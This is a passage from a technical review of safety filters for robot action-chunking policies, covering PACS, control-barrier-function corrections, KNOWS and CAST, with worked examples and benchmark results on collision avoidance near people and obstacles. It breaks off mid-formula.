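In the paper's text, PACS turns the entire chunk into a trajectory, but in the pseudocode it uses only the waypoints up to the execution horizon h. The real tests of the diffusion policy used a chunk length of H = 16 and h = 6, so the filter never receives actions 7 to 16.

The difference doesn't affect safety because, as with RAIL, the robot never executes the unchecked tail. Even action 6 doesn't need to have passed a check when the robot begins action 1, because PACS checks it later, using a newer measurement of the person. The verified part therefore extends a little way ahead of the robot and moves forward with each check, rather than being a fixed number of actions set when the chunk arrives.

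The later waypoints could still affect how smoothly the robot moves. To stop along the path, the robot needs enough path left to brake, and the path in the pseudocode ends at waypoint h. Unless the planned motion slows down before h, there may be no room for a new stop. The robot would then have to follow the previous stop, which is safe but takes longer.

### PACS in simulation

Römer and colleagues tested PACS on three simulated tasks from robomimic, a standard benchmark: lifting a block, putting a can in a bin and placing a square nut on a peg. They added a ball that moved across the tabletop in fixed patterns. The table gives success rates in percent over 100 trials per task.

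| Method | Lift | Can | Square | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard controller, no filter | 100 | 99 | 74 | 91 |
| PACS trajectories, braking switched off | 92 | 83 | 34 | 70 |
| PACS, no contact allowed | 97 | 80 | 30 | 69 |
| PACS, contact below an energy limit | 93 | 85 | 38 | 72 |
| Single-action version, no contact allowed | 97 | 26 | 0 | 41 |
| Single-action version, energy limit | 94 | 33 | 4 | 44 |
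| Control barrier function | 11 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Braking had almost no effect on the success rate, which was 70% without braking and 69% or 72% with it. But the complete system succeeded about 20 percentage points less often than the standard controller. Römer and colleagues attribute most of the loss on the square-nut task to small errors in converting gripper movements into joint movements. A policy that predicts joint movements directly, like those in their real tests, doesn't need this conversion.

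The single-action version plans a separate trajectory for each action. Earlier filters of this type accept only goals where the robot comes to rest, so the arm has to stop at every waypoint or skip some. Planning one trajectory through several waypoints raised average task success by 28 percentage points, with both versions enforcing the same safety rules.

### PACS on a real arm

Römer and colleagues ran the real-world tests on a Franka FR3 arm with three tasks. In the sorting task, the robot put red blocks into a box while a person took green ones, and no contact was allowed. In the handover task, the robot took a block from a person's hand. In the feeding task, it put a fork into a mouth and pulled it out. They trained a diffusion policy for each task, and also trained SmolVLA, a small VLA, for the handover. Each row of the table compares 30 trials without PACS to 30 with it.

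| Task and policy | Success without PACS | Time steps in violation without PACS | Success with PACS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting, diffusion policy | 77% | 67% | 80% |
| Handover, diffusion policy | 100% | 32% | 97% |
| Handover, SmolVLA | 77% | 41% | 80% |
| Feeding, diffusion policy | 63% | 85% | 63% |
| Average | 79% | 56% | 80% |

Every trial without PACS contained at least one violation, so the unfiltered policies had a safe success rate of 0%. With PACS, Römer and colleagues observed no violations, and the safe success rate was 80%.

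A violation here means that the reachable sets overlapped while the robot had more energy than the rule allowed, so a harmful contact was possible, whether or not the robot hit anyone. An unfiltered policy can break this rule just by moving at normal speed near a hand. The 56% figure therefore can't be compared with collision rates from other studies.

The experiment counted violations of the same rule that PACS enforces, so finding none shows that the filter ran correctly and in time on real hardware, but doesn't independently test the assumptions about people. Thirty trials without a violation are also compatible with a true violation rate of up to about 10% per trial.

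The feeding trials used a printed face with a hole for the mouth. The energy limit was 0.001 joules to protect the eyes. A 4 kg mass reaches that limit at about 2 centimetres per second. Römer and colleagues also ran the task with a real person, but they report only that the robot slowed near the person and moved the fork precisely.

On the sorting task, PACS succeeded in 80% of 30 trials, compared with 43% of 30 for a filter based on a control barrier function, which pushes the arm away from the person. This gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Plots of the gripper's path show the barrier filter pushing the arm into regions that the demonstrations didn't cover, and the policy often failed to recover from there. The experiment tested only one barrier filter, so a different design might do better.

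A safety check took 0.20 milliseconds on average with PACS and 0.64 milliseconds with the barrier filter. Planning a new trajectory, which happens once per chunk, took about 5 milliseconds. PACS thus fits into a one-millisecond control cycle, although a real-time guarantee depends on the slowest check rather than the average.

PACS can even save time when nobody is near. In a version of the sorting task without a person, both PACS and the standard setup succeeded in 93% of trials, but PACS averaged 21.7 seconds and the standard setup 25.2. The trajectory planner moves the arm as fast as the arm's limits allow, whereas the standard setup sends the policy's actions at a fixed rate.

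### What the guarantee leaves out

PACS needs a position for every person nearby, with a known maximum error and delay. If a camera misses a hand completely, no error bound applies. Thumm and colleagues used a motion-tracking system in their experiments, which is more reliable than an ordinary camera but hard to install in a home. The robot's own tracking error must also stay within a known bound.

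The policy has to tolerate being slowed down. Römer and colleagues gave their policies images and joint angles but no joint speeds, so an arm slowed by PACS looks to the policy much like one moving normally. A policy that also observes joint speeds might treat the slow motion as unfamiliar and make worse predictions. Some tasks also depend on speed, such as catching a ball, where the robot can't pause halfway.

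PACS never leaves the intended path, so it can't go around obstacles. If a person rests a hand on the path, the robot waits until the hand moves or the policy outputs a different path. A box in the same place could block the robot permanently. Römer and colleagues designed the filter for moving obstacles and leave planning around stationary ones to future work.

### Predicting what others will do

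A system can keep less space clear by predicting what people will probably do instead of covering everything they could do. *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (2026) does this by replacing the worst-case set in SARA shield with a statistically calibrated forecast. Planners for road traffic can hardly avoid forecasts. A car travelling at 10 m/s could be up to 80 metres away after eight seconds, and avoiding every position it could reach would rarely leave a usable road.

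Pei, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *ExecDiffuser*, measured how often a check based on such a forecast passes a bad plan. Their driving planner generates up to eight candidate paths, each eight seconds long. It discards those that leave the road or come too close to the predicted positions of other road users, then follows the best of the rest. To find the check's errors, Pei and colleagues copied the simulation at 112,840 moments and ran each candidate in its own copy.

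The check wrongly approved plans at a rate of 2.70% overall and 5.14% at intersections where something blocked the view. Most of these plans didn't end in a crash. At the blocked intersections, 2.8% of them did, and 14.4% brought the car within one second of one. These figures are rough because they come from only 906 moments in simulation.

Better forecasts of people's movement reduced the errors. When the planner assumed that everyone would keep their current speed, the overall error rate was 4.80%. A learned forecast lowered it to 3.50%, and adding a margin for the forecast's uncertainty lowered it to 2.70%. The margin also raised the rate of wrongly rejected plans from 3.4% to 4.0%.

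If the check rejects every candidate, the car carries out a prepared emergency manoeuvre. A wrongly approved plan doesn't trigger this manoeuvre, because the planner doesn't detect the error. A worst-case check would have to assume that a road user could emerge from any hidden area at full speed, so the car would have to approach each blind corner slowly enough to stop.

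## Can unsafe actions be corrected without ruining the task?

When a check fails, RAIL and PACS stop the robot. Other safety filters change the unsafe actions so the robot can keep working. The change keeps the arm away from an obstacle, but it also moves the arm somewhere the policy didn't plan for, so the remaining actions in the chunk may no longer suit the arm's position.

### How a barrier filter changes an action

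Most of these filters use a control barrier function, B. A simple choice for B is the distance from the robot to the nearest obstacle, minus a safety margin, so that B is zero at the boundary of the forbidden zone. At each control step, the filter computes the action closest to the policy's proposal that satisfies

$$B_{t+1} \ge (1-\alpha)\,B_t,$$

where α is a number between 0 and 1. The robot may therefore use up at most a fraction α of its remaining distance in one step.

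Suppose the robot is 0.20 m from the boundary, α is 0.2, and the policy proposes steps of 0.05 m straight towards the obstacle. In the first step, B must stay at or above 0.16 m, so the filter shortens the step to 0.040 m. In the second, B must stay at or above 0.128 m, so the filter shortens the step to 0.032 m. After two steps the robot has moved 0.072 m instead of 0.10 m, which leaves it 0.028 m behind the plan.

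Neither original step would have caused a collision. The filter shortens them so the robot slows down gradually. With α = 1, the rule becomes an ordinary collision check, which would pass four full steps and block the fifth. With α = 0.9, the filter would pass the first three steps and shorten the fourth from 5 cm to 4.5 cm.

The 2.8 cm lag affects the actions that follow. Filters of this kind usually change only the arm's movement and pass on the gripper command, so if the third action closes the gripper, the gripper closes 2.8 cm short of the object. If the actions are target positions instead of displacements, the third target is 7.8 cm away instead of 5 cm, and the filter has to shorten that movement too.

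### Correcting one action at a time

AEGIS, the filter presented in *VLSA*, checks each action just before the robot executes it and changes only actions that pose a risk. It does this by solving a quadratic program, which means minimising a squared cost under linear constraints, and a computer can do this within milliseconds. Because AEGIS runs before every action, it can use the latest obstacle positions.

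However, the filter does not account for later actions. When a robot heads straight for an obstacle, the closest allowed action is usually a shorter step in the same direction, not a step to the side. After ten steps, the robot in the example would be 2.1 cm from the boundary, still moving slowly forwards and no closer to getting round the obstacle. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (English, Zheng and Ewetz, 2026) illustrates this with a simulated point robot, for which single-action filtering often leads to long detours or deadlock.

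### Correcting the whole chunk

Cui and colleagues designed a filter for LIBERO-Safety that corrects all the actions of a chunk together. They argue that separate corrections overreact to small disturbances and make the arm jitter. Their filter takes the policy's actions û₀ to û₍H−1₎ and computes new actions u that solve

$$\min_{u,\,\xi}\;\sum_{k=0}^{H-1}\lVert u_k-\hat u_k\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_{k=1}^{H-1}\lVert u_k-u_{k-1}\rVert^2+\rho\sum_{k=0}^{H-1}\xi_k$$

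under the conditions

$$B_{k+1}\ge(1-\alpha)B_k-\xi_k,\qquad \xi_k\ge 0 .$$

The first sum keeps the new chunk close to the policy's chunk. The second makes neighbouring actions similar so that the arm moves smoothly, but it also alters chunks that are already safe, unless all their actions are the same. The third penalizes the slack ξ, the amount by which a step may break the barrier rule.

Because the changes are squared, an early, gentle detour has a smaller penalty than a late, sharp one. Suppose the gripper has to be 4 cm further to the left by action 8. Making the whole change in one action gives a penalty of 4² = 16, while moving an extra 0.5 cm left in each of eight actions gives 8 × 0.5² = 2.

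The slack ensures that the problem always has a solution, but the solver may return an action that breaks the rule if obeying it would add more to the objective than the penalty for breaking it. In the worked example, with distances in metres and only the first step considered, a penalty weight ρ of 0.02 or more keeps the step at 4 cm, while ρ = 0.01 gives a step of 4.5 cm. The filter therefore makes violations less likely but does not rule them out.

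This is the filter that steered the real arm around the fragile bottle. Cui and colleagues state that it causes considerably less jitter than single-action filtering, but they report no collision or success rates for it. Like any check made once per chunk, its result becomes outdated if an obstacle moves unexpectedly.

### Correcting the chunk while the policy generates it

Like a diffusion policy, π0.5 refines each chunk over several rounds. It uses *flow matching*, in which a network computes the direction in which to change the chunk in each round. A filter can correct the unfinished chunk between rounds, and the network continues from the corrected version.

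Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *SafeDiffuser*, did this for diffusion models that plan a sequence of future states. In each round, the model proposes a change to every planned state xₖ. A quadratic program then finds the closest change uₖ for which

$$\frac{dB}{dx}(x_k)\,u_k+\alpha\big(B(x_k)\big)\ge 0 .$$

This is the same barrier rule, but it limits how B changes between successive refinement rounds instead of successive control steps. Here α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0.

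Because the plan starts as noise, many of its states lie inside obstacles at first, and the rule has to push them out before the last round. If each round removes only a fixed fraction of the violation, such as a fifth, the violation never reaches zero. *MA-SafeDiffuser* (Ravish, Kushwaha et al., 2026) extends the method to several robots and shows that a suitable function α, with small enough refinement steps, gets the states out in a finite number of rounds.

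The rule can also trap parts of a plan. Once a state is outside an obstacle, later rounds can't move it through the obstacle to the other side. If the noise puts one state to the left of a wall and the next to the right, they may stay there, even though no robot could move from one to the other. Xiao and colleagues propose either allowing slack in the early rounds and removing it by the end, or starting with a looser boundary and tightening it until it matches the real one.

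English and colleagues correct the chunks of π0.5, without retraining it. Their version of the policy predicts ten actions in ten rounds. After each round, a program adds up the planned movements to predict the gripper's next ten positions. It computes B at each position as the clearance minus 1 cm, and it applies the barrier rule with α = 0.9. If any step breaks the rule, the program solves

$$\min_{\delta}\lVert\delta\rVert^2\quad\text{such that}\quad B_j(a+\delta)\ge(1-\alpha)\,B_{j-1}(a+\delta),\qquad j=1,\dots,10,$$

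where a is the current chunk and δ is the correction. The correction has 30 entries, three directions of movement for each of ten actions, and finding it takes less than a millisecond. The program adds δ to the chunk before the next round, so the network can adapt the other parts of the chunk, including the moment when the gripper closes.

They tested the method on SafeLIBERO's static obstacles. "Long tasks" are those with several stages, such as putting two objects in a basket.

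| Method | Episodes without a collision | Task success | Task success on long tasks | Average steps per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 without a filter | 18.7% | 50.9% | 35.8% | 278 |
| AEGIS (one action at a time) | 77.9% | 68.1% | 43.8% | 262 |
| Correction during generation | 82.8% | 81.6% | 76.8% | 300 |

The method avoided collisions in about 5 percentage points more episodes than AEGIS and completed the task in 13.5 points more. English and colleagues don't report safe success, the share of episodes in which the robot completes the task without a collision. The collision-avoidance and completion rates imply that it is between 64.4% and 81.6% for their method and between 46.0% and 68.1% for AEGIS, so their method is probably better on this measure too.

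The robot still collided in 17% of episodes. The last correction comes after the last round, so the finished chunk satisfies the rule whenever the solver finds a solution. These collisions must therefore come mainly from solver failures or from differences between the model and the simulated robot. The model covers only the gripper, and English and colleagues describe a task in which the obstacle forces the arm to bend unusually.

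The distance formula is another likely cause. It treats the gripper as an ellipsoid and measures to the point on its surface in the direction of the obstacle's centre. That isn't always the nearest point, so the formula can overestimate the clearance but never underestimate it. For example, suppose the gripper has semi-axes of 6 cm and 12 cm, and the obstacle's centre is offset from the gripper's centre by 12 cm along each of them. The formula puts the gripper's surface 9.4 cm from the obstacle's centre, but the true distance is 8.5 cm, and this 0.9 cm error uses up most of the 1 cm margin. On one task, the method avoided collisions in only 46% of episodes, compared with 78% for AEGIS, and English and colleagues suspect that the ellipsoid approximation is to blame.

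### Deciding what counts as an obstacle

A filter can't treat every object as an obstacle, because the robot has to touch a bowl it is supposed to pick up. English and colleagues used the simulator to identify which objects were obstacles and where they were, but a real robot has to work this out from its camera images and the instruction.

AEGIS uses a vision-language model to read the instruction, identify the most critical obstacle in the image and locate it in space. Reasoning loops of this kind are slow, running at about one cycle per second according to the survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026). *Your Model Already Knows* reports that existing filters therefore usually run such a model only once, at the start of an episode.

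The same paper introduces KNOWS, a filter that obtains the information from the policy itself. VLAs contain *attention heads*, parts of the network that give each region of the image a weight. The researchers recorded all the heads of π0.5 during four episodes and found a few that put much of their weight on the object the arm was about to approach or the place where it would put something down. They used the strongest head in all their main tests. At every control step, KNOWS does the following:

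1. It tracks each movable object and updates the position of an ellipsoid drawn around it.
2. It adds up the head's attention to each object over the last few images and divides the total by the object's area in the image, so that large objects don't win merely because of their size.
3. If one object is clearly ahead, KNOWS treats it as the target and all others as obstacles. Otherwise, it treats every object as an obstacle.
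4. It corrects the next action with a quadratic program that contains one barrier constraint per obstacle. If the program has no solution, the robot stops.

The researchers tested KNOWS on SafeLIBERO's static obstacles and on a new version with a moving obstacle. They compared it with a filter that receives the obstacle's exact position from the simulator at the start and never updates it. The table gives averages over the benchmark's four groups of tasks, with 50 episodes per task.

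| Obstacles | Method | Task success | Collision rate | Safe success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static | No filter | 56.4% | 82.3% | 15.8% |
| Static | Position from the start | 70.4% | 20.8% | 59.4% |
| Static | KNOWS | 69.3% | 27.4% | 56.8% |
| Moving | No filter | 69.4% | 76.3% | 21.4% |
| Moving | Position from the start | 63.5% | 70.8% | 25.5% |
| Moving | KNOWS | 69.1% | 26.9% | 55.8% |

With static obstacles, KNOWS did nearly as well as the filter with exact information, except on the long tasks. When the obstacle was in the arm's path on those tasks, the collision rate was 39.5% with KNOWS and 14% with the exact-information filter. With moving obstacles, the filter that never updated was barely better than no filter, and KNOWS had a collision rate 44 percentage points lower.

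This gap doesn't show how much the attention head contributed, because KNOWS differs from the comparison filter in two ways. It updates the obstacles' positions, and it decides at every step which object is the target. A filter that kept its original choice of obstacle but tracked that obstacle's position might have done about as well.

Reading the attention head takes 0.8 milliseconds. The complete filter takes 49.3 milliseconds on average, mostly for finding and locating the objects. The control step lasts 50 milliseconds, which leaves almost no room for steps that take longer than average. The policy also needs 243 milliseconds per chunk of eight actions, so the system can keep up only if the policy and the filter run at the same time.

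Like many filters for VLAs, KNOWS protects only the gripper, and its developers saw the elbow and upper arm collide occasionally. *MOSAIC* (2026) instead trains the policy to attend to obstacles near any part of the arm. This may help the policy avoid them, but it doesn't add a constraint that the robot must obey.

### When a correction guarantees the constraint

If the barrier rule holds at every step, B can't become negative. It starts at or above zero and keeps at least the fraction 1 − α each time, so after t steps

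$$B_t\ge(1-\alpha)^t B_0\ge 0 .$$

This proof assumes that the robot starts in an allowed state, that it moves exactly as predicted, and that at every step the filter can find an action that obeys the rule. Like a sampled collision check, it covers only the robot's state at the end of each step.

The last assumption can easily fail for a robot with momentum. Suppose the robot in the worked example is moving at 1 m/s and can brake at 5 m/s². Even at full braking, it travels 4.4 cm in the next 50-millisecond step, which exceeds the filter's limit of 4 cm. Distance alone works as a barrier only if the robot can change its speed almost instantly. For other robots, Xiao and colleagues refer to *high-order* barrier functions, which also account for how fast the distance is changing.

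KNOWS has the same limitation. When it finds no allowed action, it commands zero movement, but a fast-moving arm needs time to stop. It also enforces only a linear approximation of its barrier, and it relies on a separate controller to convert gripper movements into joint movements. KNOWS describes the barrier as a practical safety margin, not a formal certificate.

Under their assumptions, the theorems in *SafeDiffuser* guarantee that every planned state satisfies the constraint after the last round, with probability 1 for the basic method. They don't guarantee that the robot will follow the plan or stay safe between planned states. *SafeDiffuser* leaves the motion between states to a lower-level controller with its own barrier functions. *CoBL-Diffusion* (2024) also distinguishes a guarantee for the refinement procedure from one that holds over the time in which the robot moves.

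Ravish and colleagues therefore add a second filter, which they call essential for the safety of the executed motion, to correct each movement just before execution. By default, their method enforces the rule during generation only at the first planned position. Their proof also covers later positions if the program enforces the rule there for a few rounds, or if the generator's smoothing carries the safety margin along the plan. The proof also requires smooth barriers, small steps and a solution in every round.

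A plan can satisfy every distance constraint and still be impossible for the arm to execute. Sayar, Daş and colleagues (2026) address this in *D-SafeMPC* by combining barrier functions with a model predictive controller, which plans with a model of the robot's dynamics and refines the trajectory in every round. They report better safety and task success than earlier methods on a simulated Franka arm, and also ran the method on a real one.

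### Can the policy continue after a correction?

Corrections can push the arm into positions that the demonstrations didn't cover, as the barrier filter did in the PACS sorting task. If the policy's next chunk is worse as a result, it may need a larger correction. English and colleagues say this is why AEGIS has weak results on long tasks, where the arm passes the obstacles repeatedly and the deviations add up. A method that only selects among the policy's own chunks, like Moroncelli's, doesn't edit the actions.

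The results on long tasks don't prove the explanation. AEGIS has a lookahead of one action and English and colleagues' method has a lookahead of ten, so the longer lookahead could account for much of the improvement. A filter that corrects all ten actions after generation would separate the two effects, but their comparison doesn't include one.

Corrections also often improve task success, probably because they prevent collisions that would have ended the attempt. AEGIS raised task success from 50.9% to 68.1% overall, and even on long tasks it rose from 35.8% to 43.8%. But on one group of tasks with moving obstacles, KNOWS lowered task success from 86.5% to 66.5% while raising safe success from 14.5% to 54.5%.

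The size of the detour seems to matter a lot. In *Dynamically Constraining Diffusion Policies During Inference*, Fiedler, Vahl and Zhang closed off part of the workspace in the T-shaped block task from *Diffusion Policy*. Whenever an unfinished action lay in the forbidden area, their program replaced it with a partly random one and pushed it towards the allowed area. They used an existing diffusion policy without retraining it and ran 25 episodes of 200 actions per setting. The score is 1 when the block covers at least 95% of the target. The table shows results without the correction and with its strongest version.

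| Forbidden area | Score without → with correction | Forbidden actions per episode, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| Left tenth of the workspace | 0.92 → 0.92 | 2.4 → 0 |
| Small square in the centre | 0.94 → 0.88 | 6.3 → 2.4 |
| Larger square in the centre | 0.91 → 0.76 | 32.3 → 9.5 |
| Left half of the workspace | 0.96 → 0.48 | 104.6 → 3.8 |

Keeping the pusher out of a narrow strip at the edge did not lower the score, but closing off half the workspace halved it. Part of that loss is probably unavoidable, because the pusher can no longer reach some of the positions it needs. A gentler version of the correction left the score for the larger square at 0.96, but the policy still produced 20 forbidden actions per episode. With so few episodes, differences of a few hundredths in the score mean little.

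The correction makes violations rarer but doesn't guarantee that none occur, and some episodes may start inside the forbidden area. Fiedler and colleagues also acknowledge that their method can't plan a route around an obstacle. They consider this less of a problem when the obstacle is a person working with the robot, who will probably move out of the way eventually.

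## Can the robot choose a chunk that already passes the check?

A robot can draw several chunks from a diffusion policy and execute one that already passes the check, instead of correcting one that fails. Moroncelli calls this method CAST (Certified Action Selection at Test time). It leaves the trained policy unchanged and handles constraints that appear only after training, such as a new shelf, a person reaching across the table or a limit on how hard the motors may work.

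### How CAST chooses

In each round, CAST does the following:

1. The policy produces N chunks from the same observation, usually eight.
2. A safety check tests each chunk and discards those that fail.
3. A critic, made up of five small neural networks, scores the remaining chunks by how likely they are to lead to task success. The robot executes the one with the highest average score.
4. If no chunk passes, the robot uses a fallback. This is either a barrier filter's correction of one of the chunks or the backup manoeuvre that passed the check together with the last accepted chunk.

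The basic version of the critic learns from recordings of the policy running, before anyone knows what the constraint will be. It ranks only chunks that have passed the check, so a bad score can waste time or make the task fail, but it can't get a chunk that fails the check accepted. A round takes about 15 milliseconds on a simulated task of putting a can in a bin.

The check predicts where the robot and the hazard will be at each step, both during the actions to be executed and during a backup that follows them. With a barrier function B that measures clearance, a chunk passes if

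$$\min_{1\le j\le h+m}\Big[B(\hat p_j,\hat\xi_j)-\delta-q_j-r_j\Big]\ge 0 .$$

Here h is the number of actions to execute, m is the number of backup steps, and p̂ⱼ and ξ̂ⱼ are the predicted positions of the robot and the hazard after j steps. (Moroncelli writes T for h and H for m.) The margin δ allows for errors in predicting the robot, and qⱼ allows for errors in forecasting the hazard. The last term, rⱼ = (1 − α)ʲB₀, comes from the barrier rule, where B₀ is the clearance at the start of the chunk. During the backup, rⱼ is zero.

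Suppose the robot starts with 20 cm of clearance, α is 0.5, δ is 2 cm and q₄ is 3 cm. Then r₄ is 1.25 cm, so the predicted clearance at the fourth step must be at least 6.25 cm. A chunk that comes within 6 cm of the hazard at that step fails, even if its predicted path touches nothing.

If the prediction errors stay within δ and qⱼ, the real clearance is at least rⱼ, which is never negative. The constraint therefore holds at every step of every executed chunk that passed, regardless of how the critic scores the chunks or how many the policy samples. Like other checks of this kind, this one doesn't cover motion between steps.

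The check doesn't cover the tail, the predicted actions that the robot doesn't execute. On Square, the task of placing a nut on a peg, the policy predicts 16 actions and the robot executes 8, so an accepted chunk has a verified length of 8. In several of the obstacle tests with the can, m is zero, so there is no backup. The check then covers only the chunk's four actions, or 0.2 seconds, and verifies that this prefix is collision-free but doesn't verify a stop after it.

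### Results on the can task

Moroncelli tested CAST only in simulation. On the can task, the constraints were a moving cylinder, a cylinder that moves faster than the hand, a limit on the average effort of the commands, a ceiling with a wall, and a pillar. The table shows the percentage of episodes that succeeded safely, out of 200 per constraint.

| Method | Moving obstacle | Fast obstacle | Effort budget | Ceiling and wall | Pillar |
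|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 34 | 28 | 0 | 8 | 17 |
| Barrier filter (scaling for the budget) | 61 | 49 | 37 | 47 | 53 |
| First passing chunk, no critic | 60 | 53 | 39 | 47 | 49 |
| Critic's favourite, then filter | 89 | 81 | 46 | 72 | 86 |
| CAST | 89 | 85 | 70 | 79 | 86 |

CAST violated a constraint in at most 0.5% of episodes, compared with up to 2.5% for the filter and 73.5% for the policy alone. CAST's advantage over the filter in safe success is much larger than the difference in their violation rates, so most of that advantage must come from completing the task more often.

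The other rows suggest that the critic is the reason. Executing the first passing chunk worked no better than correcting a chunk, except for a small gain with the fast obstacle and the budget. Without any constraint, the policy completed the task in only 56% of episodes, but this rose to 91% when the critic picked the best of eight chunks. Shuffling the critic's scores removed CAST's advantage over the filter.

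Checking before ranking matters when a correction would have to be large. A small detour is usually enough to avoid an obstacle, and in those tests filtering the critic's top-ranked chunk did about as well as CAST. To meet the effort budget, the filter has to weaken the whole movement. At a tighter budget than the one in the table, CAST reached 53% and filtering the top-ranked chunk only 16%. The order made less difference on Square, where the budgets required smaller cuts and ranking first did slightly better.

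The budget column understates how well the plain filter can do, because the filter limits the effort of every chunk, while CAST only has to keep the average within the budget. In another set of runs under the same rule as CAST, scaling reached 46%, against 71% for CAST.

Selection also keeps the robot close to behaviour the policy has learned. Moroncelli proves that CAST never makes any kind of chunk more than N times as likely as it is among the policy's own passing chunks. A filter that instead moves actions to the edge of the allowed region can produce actions the policy would never have generated.

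### How often a passing chunk exists

CAST can only choose a passing chunk if the policy proposes one. Let β be the probability that a single chunk passes the check in the current situation. The probability that a batch of N independent chunks contains at least one that passes is the *availability*,

$$1-(1-\beta)^N .$$

With β = 0.2 and N = 8, all eight chunks fail with probability 0.8⁸, or about 17%, so at least one passes 83% of the time. But a task takes many rounds, and the chance of having a passing chunk in every one of ten independent rounds with the same β is only 16%. Raising that figure to 95% would take 24 chunks per round.

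Real rounds aren't independent, because a robot in a difficult situation will probably still be in one when it next replans. β may drop to zero in such situations. If the policy never proposes a chunk that passes the check, drawing more chunks doesn't help.

Moroncelli varied the size of the moving cylinder on the can task. With a radius of 3 or 6 cm, CAST violated the constraint in fewer than 0.5% of episodes. The rate rose to 6% at 9 cm and to 32% at 12 cm, where the filter's rate was about the same. By then, batches frequently had no passing chunk, so the fallback was often in control.

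### Passing chunks that lead to a dead end

A chunk can pass the check and still take the robot to a place where later chunks fail. In one experiment, a simulated wheeled robot has learned to go around an obstacle on either side, and a new forbidden zone blocks one of the two routes. The first chunks on the blocked route pass the check because the zone is still far ahead. By the time the zone is close enough to affect the check, only chunks that brake pass. CAST kept the robot out of the zone in every episode, but the robot stopped short of the goal in 15% of them.

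The *viability* of a passing chunk is the probability that, after executing it, the robot will keep finding passing chunks over the next L rounds or reach the goal first. The definition assumes a simple controller that picks the first passing chunk each time. A variant called CAST-V estimates viability by simulating usually four continuations of each candidate, drawing four chunks per round, and counting how many continuations never run out of passing chunks. The robot then executes the chunk the critic ranks highest among those with an estimated viability of at least 50%. If no chunk reaches 50%, it executes the one with the highest estimated viability.

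Another variant, CAST-VL, replaces the simulated continuations with a small network that learns viability from recordings. The training label for each recorded chunk is 1 if the next L rounds all had a passing chunk and nothing failed, and 0 otherwise.

The table gives safe success for the wheeled robot and for a simulated quadrotor with a no-fly zone. Each robot's results cover three trained policies, with 500 scenarios per policy. The planner in the third row samples many motions using an exact model of the robot, a map and the goal. It doesn't use the trained policies.

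| Method | Wheeled robot | Quadrotor | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 48% | 36% | not reported |
| Barrier filter | 72% | 44% | not reported |
| Sampling planner | 91% | 61% | 0.9 / 13.6 ms |
| CAST | 81% | 68% | 1.7 / 2.8 ms |
| CAST-V | 99% | 93% | 18.4 / 135.7 ms |
| CAST-VL | 95% | 98% | 1.7 / 2.9 ms |

A robot can satisfy one constraint and still be unsafe. The barrier filter always kept the quadrotor out of the no-fly zone, but its changes to the thrust made the quadrotor crash in 56% of episodes.

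Looking ahead helps only if it reaches past the point where the robot commits to a route. For the wheeled robot, looking one, two or four rounds ahead gave 80% to 83%, about the same as plain CAST, while looking eight rounds (3.2 seconds) ahead gave 99%. Ranking by viability alone did just as well, so the critic added almost nothing here.

Alternatively, a critic can be trained to account for the zone. Moroncelli trained one on recordings relabelled with randomly placed zones, and CAST then reached 98% with the wheeled robot and 100% with the quadrotor. Training such a critic requires knowing in advance what kind of constraint to expect, whereas CAST-V needs only a model to simulate.

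CAST-V did worse than CAST on parts of the can task. Its safe success rate was 77% with two new pillar positions, compared with 88% for CAST, and 43% with a tight effort budget, compared with 64%. In these cases, CAST's choice usually left the policy able to continue, and keeping more options open slowed progress. For these tests, CAST-V simulated the future in an exact copy of the simulator, which a real robot doesn't have.

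The results with the wheeled robot also depend on an accurate model. When Moroncelli made the robot's actuators 30% weaker without updating the check's model, CAST broke the constraint in 38% of episodes with the worst of the three policies, compared with 6.4% for CAST-V and 1.6% for CAST-VL. The proof doesn't apply here because the robot no longer stays within δ of its predicted position. Choosing chunks that leave more options seems to have kept the robot further from breaking the constraint.

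### Why drawing more chunks can hurt

Having more chunks to choose from makes it more likely that at least one passes the check, but also gives the critic more chances to be wrong. On the can task with a 6 cm obstacle, safe success was 56% with one chunk, 87% with two, 89% with four and 87% with eight, but fell to 77% with 32.

The critic's worst errors matter most because the robot executes the chunk with the highest score. Suppose the critic greatly overrates 1% of passing chunks. A batch of eight passing chunks then has about an 8% chance of containing at least one overrated chunk, and a batch of 32 has about a 28% chance. When a batch does contain one, the robot tends to execute it.

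The loss was far greater with the wheeled robot, where CAST's safe success dropped from 81% with 8 chunks to 37% with 256 and 14% with 1,024. Even an accurate critic can fail here, because it learned to predict task success without the forbidden zone. Suppose the critic scores the blocked route slightly higher than the open one. If a single chunk has a 50% chance of following the open route, a robot choosing among eight chunks takes that route only if all eight follow it, which has a probability of 0.4%.

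### Calibrating the forecast of a moving hazard

For a moving hazard, the margins qⱼ must cover forecast errors. CAST can set them with *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that uses past forecast errors to choose a margin with a known chance of being large enough. *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (2022) applied this method to robots moving among pedestrians and cars.

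Moroncelli's version starts with n recorded runs of the hazard. For each run, the program finds the largest forecast error, measured relative to a typical error at that point in the forecast. It sorts these n scores and takes the one with rank

$$\lceil (n+1)(1-\varepsilon)\rceil ,$$

counting from the smallest, where ε is the accepted probability of failure. Multiplying the typical errors by this score gives the margins. With 99 runs and ε = 5%, the program takes the 95th smallest score.

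If a new run comes from the same conditions as the recorded ones, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the 100. The run therefore has at least a 95% chance of staying within the margins. *Safe-Ballbot* (2026) points out that this works with any forecaster and any pattern of movement. A poor forecaster only makes the margins larger.

The guarantee is weaker if each step's margin is calibrated separately. *Safe-Ballbot* gets a guarantee for the whole forecast by dividing ε among the steps. For ten steps and ε = 5%, each step may fail only 0.5% of the time, which requires at least 199 recordings and wider margins. Moroncelli avoids this division by scoring each run by its worst error.

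On the can task, the hazard left the margins at some point in 57% of CAST's episodes with separate 99% margins for each step, but in only 4.5% with margins calibrated for entire episodes at ε = 5%. The episode-level margins were 30% wider, and safe success was 64% instead of 70%. CAST had no collisions with either kind of margin in 200 episodes, even when the hazard left the margins.

Moroncelli proves that the probability of violating the constraint at any time in an episode is at most

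$$\varepsilon + P(\text{the robot's own prediction error exceeds the remaining clearance}),$$

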